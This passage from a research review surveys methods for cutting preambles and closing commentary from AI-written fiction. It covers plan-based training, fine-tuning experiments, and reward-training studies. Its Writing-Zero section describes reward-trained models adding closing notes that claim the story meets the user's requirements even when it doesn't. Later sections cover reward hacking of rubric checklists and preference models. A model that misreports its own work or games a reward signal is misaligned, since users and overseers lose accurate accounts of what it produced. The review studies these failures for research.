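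No one had written a request for any of these books, so other language models created them. They summarized each book scene by scene, then by chapter, then as a whole, and finally wrote a request that the book could have answered. Training reverses this order, so the model receives the request and has to produce the plans, from general to detailed, and the original chapters.

The mask covers only the request, so the model also learns to write the plans, which make up about 39 percent of the tokens. A plan is writing about the book, like a synopsis, but it does no harm here because each part has its own header, so software can separate plans from chapters. The headers also replace the usual labels for user and assistant, which removes one cue for answering the request like a message. During generation, the software forces the headers to appear in the right order.

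Zierstek and colleagues wrote 360 requests and tested the resulting first chapters on seven properties drawn from narrative theory. Language models extracted information from each chapter, and fixed rules determined whether the chapter passed. The trained model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven properties and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. It passed the test for leaving a mystery unresolved at the end of the chapter 32.2 percent of the time, while the other two models each passed less than 8 percent of the time.

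That is decent evidence of a shift away from explanatory prose, at least in opening chapters, but none of the seven tests counts preambles or closing notes. Even a low rate of preambles wouldn't show the effect of training alone, because the software sets the headers.

The trained model was poor at following its own plans. The short preview of an original story scored 93.7 percent for matching the request, but the book plan scored only 54.2 percent for matching the preview, and the first chapter scored 39.2 percent for matching the book plan. For fan fiction, the scores were 86.0, 28.1 and 31.1 percent. A writer who wants a particular plot might reasonably prefer a chat model that opens with "Certainly!" but follows the plot. However, only the trained model was scored, so these results don't show how much of the weakness comes from training on books.

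The model kept some ability to follow instructions, and still solved roughly half of the GSM8K school mathematics problems when asked in an instruction format. This surprised the researchers, since they had trained it only on books and plans. They suspect the base model had already seen instruction data, and are considering using an older base model or a new one of their own.

### A retrieved example or a trained writer

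Li and colleagues wanted a model to write stories whose suspense or humour rises and falls as it does in human writing. Meta text wasn't their subject, but they compared a worked example with fine-tuning on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B.

Each test gave the model the beginning of a human-written story or stand-up routine and had it write the rest one segment at a time. One version of the model received no example, and another received a complete story or routine from the training set, chosen for its similarity to the beginning. A third had been fine-tuned on the training texts. In the researchers' own method, a separate fine-tuned model predicts how suspenseful or funny the next segment should be, and the unmodified model tries to match that level when it writes the segment.

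GPT-5.4-mini rated the suspense or humour after each segment from 0 to 100. The error in the table is the average distance between these ratings and those of the human original, using the closest of ten attempts. Claude Opus 5 rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Writer | Suspense: error | Suspense: coherence | Humour: error | Humour: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 8.30 | 3.90 | 8.97 | 3.68 |
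| One retrieved example | 8.69 | 3.87 | 9.67 | 3.62 |
| Fine-tuned writer | 5.50 | 3.34 | 7.94 | 2.59 |
| Predicted levels | 7.32 | 3.75 | 6.98 | 3.59 |
| Human original | – | 4.16 | – | 3.41 |

The retrieved example didn't help. Fine-tuning brought the suspense much closer to the human pattern but made the writing considerably less coherent. The judge scored the human comedians lower than the unmodified model, so part of the drop for humour may come from faithfully imitating how comedians talk. Imitation can't explain the whole drop, because the fine-tuned writer scored well below the comedians too.

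A fine-tuned model can also learn more than its trainers intended. When Li and colleagues asked a model fine-tuned on adult stand-up for a children's routine about the lion and the mouse, it told the audience that "you need a good lawyer". A model trained on story text to stop it from commenting on the story could also learn the period, subject matter and sentence rhythms of its training stories.

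The experiment provides little evidence about which method better prevents commentary. Even the fine-tuned writer was told, when prompted for stories, to write narrative prose "rather than an outline, bullet list, or commentary". In the suspense test, the writers without fine-tuning had to return short bullet points in a fixed data format, and the software generated a new output whenever the format was wrong. An output with a preamble would have failed that check and been left out of the results.

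### Reward training that adds commentary

A model can learn from scores for its own outputs instead of copying good texts. In one study, this kind of training made meta text worse. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that finish a piece of creative writing and then add meta text, usually a closing note, explaining at length how well the piece meets the user's requirements, even when it doesn't.

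Jia and colleagues trained the base model Qwen3-32B in two ways. In one, a reward model fitted to preference data gave each reply a single score. In the other, a judge compared two replies, wrote a critique based on principles of good writing, and scored both. The table gives average reply lengths on an internal creative-writing test for these two models and for a model fine-tuned on example replies. The paper's table gives no unit for length.

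| Training | Whole reply | Explanation | Explanation as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Example replies | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The shares assume that the explanation counts towards the length of the reply. This is one of the few published measurements of something very close to meta text in creative writing, and the differences are large. But the two reward-trained models also used different training algorithms, so the judge may not be the only cause of the difference between them. The data were mostly Chinese, and average lengths don't show whether many replies had a short explanation or a few had a very long one.

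The public benchmark WritingBench did not detect the problem. The model trained on single scores got 8.87 on it, the highest result in the study, although some of the model's output during training had turned into gibberish. On the researchers' own test, which they report agrees well with human judgments, the same model scored 2.83, while the model trained with the pairwise judge scored 3.84.

Checklists for scoring replies may have a similar gap. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that 90.2 percent of the weight in the checklists they analysed rewards a reply for containing something, while only 8.6 percent checks correctness or penalizes unwanted content. A story with a preamble and a closing note could score as well under such a checklist as the same story without them.

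### Penalizing a habit during training

Nobody seems to have published a test of preference training aimed specifically at preambles before fiction. The simplest test would use pairs of replies containing the same story, one with a preamble and one without, and always mark the reply without a preamble as better. Because the replies would otherwise be identical, the model could learn only about the preamble.

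A related experiment penalizes bad habits as they appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model to write replies for a counsellor and another to write short stories. Every five training steps, a language model looked through 32 recent outputs for repeated habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add one to a list. A second model checked every output against the list. The reward became:

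reward = score from the reward model − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the output

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that started with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. With penalties, it rose in the same way until "Okay" openings were penalized too. A counsellor's "Okay" isn't meta text, but like "Certainly!" before a story, it is a short, harmless opening that becomes tiresome when most replies start with it.

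The size of such a penalty matters. In the invented example about raters who slightly prefer preambles, a score advantage of 0.20 raised the share of preambles from 20 to 65 percent. A penalty of 0.5 turns that advantage into −0.30. With β still at 0.1, this multiplies the original odds of a preamble by e⁻³, or about 0.05, and the share falls to about 1 percent.

The penalties also improved the stories. At the end of training with the penalties, the story writer scored 60.5 on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 54.8 without them. Almost all the stories written without penalties contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

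That model's private reasoning changed too. The training prompts came from r/WritingPrompts, and the share of reasoning texts that named the forum rose from 1 to 59 percent, even though the reward model didn't directly score the reasoning. Such remarks would be meta text in a story. They don't bother the reader when they appear in the reasoning, but they show that reward training can increase talk about the task outside the text being scored.

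Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies in which the preferred reply had none of the listed habits and the other had at least one, then trained a new counsellor with the corrected reward model. Its benchmark scores again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, and most of the habits it developed were new. A developer who trains against "Certainly!" should therefore check whether the model has started to add closing notes instead.
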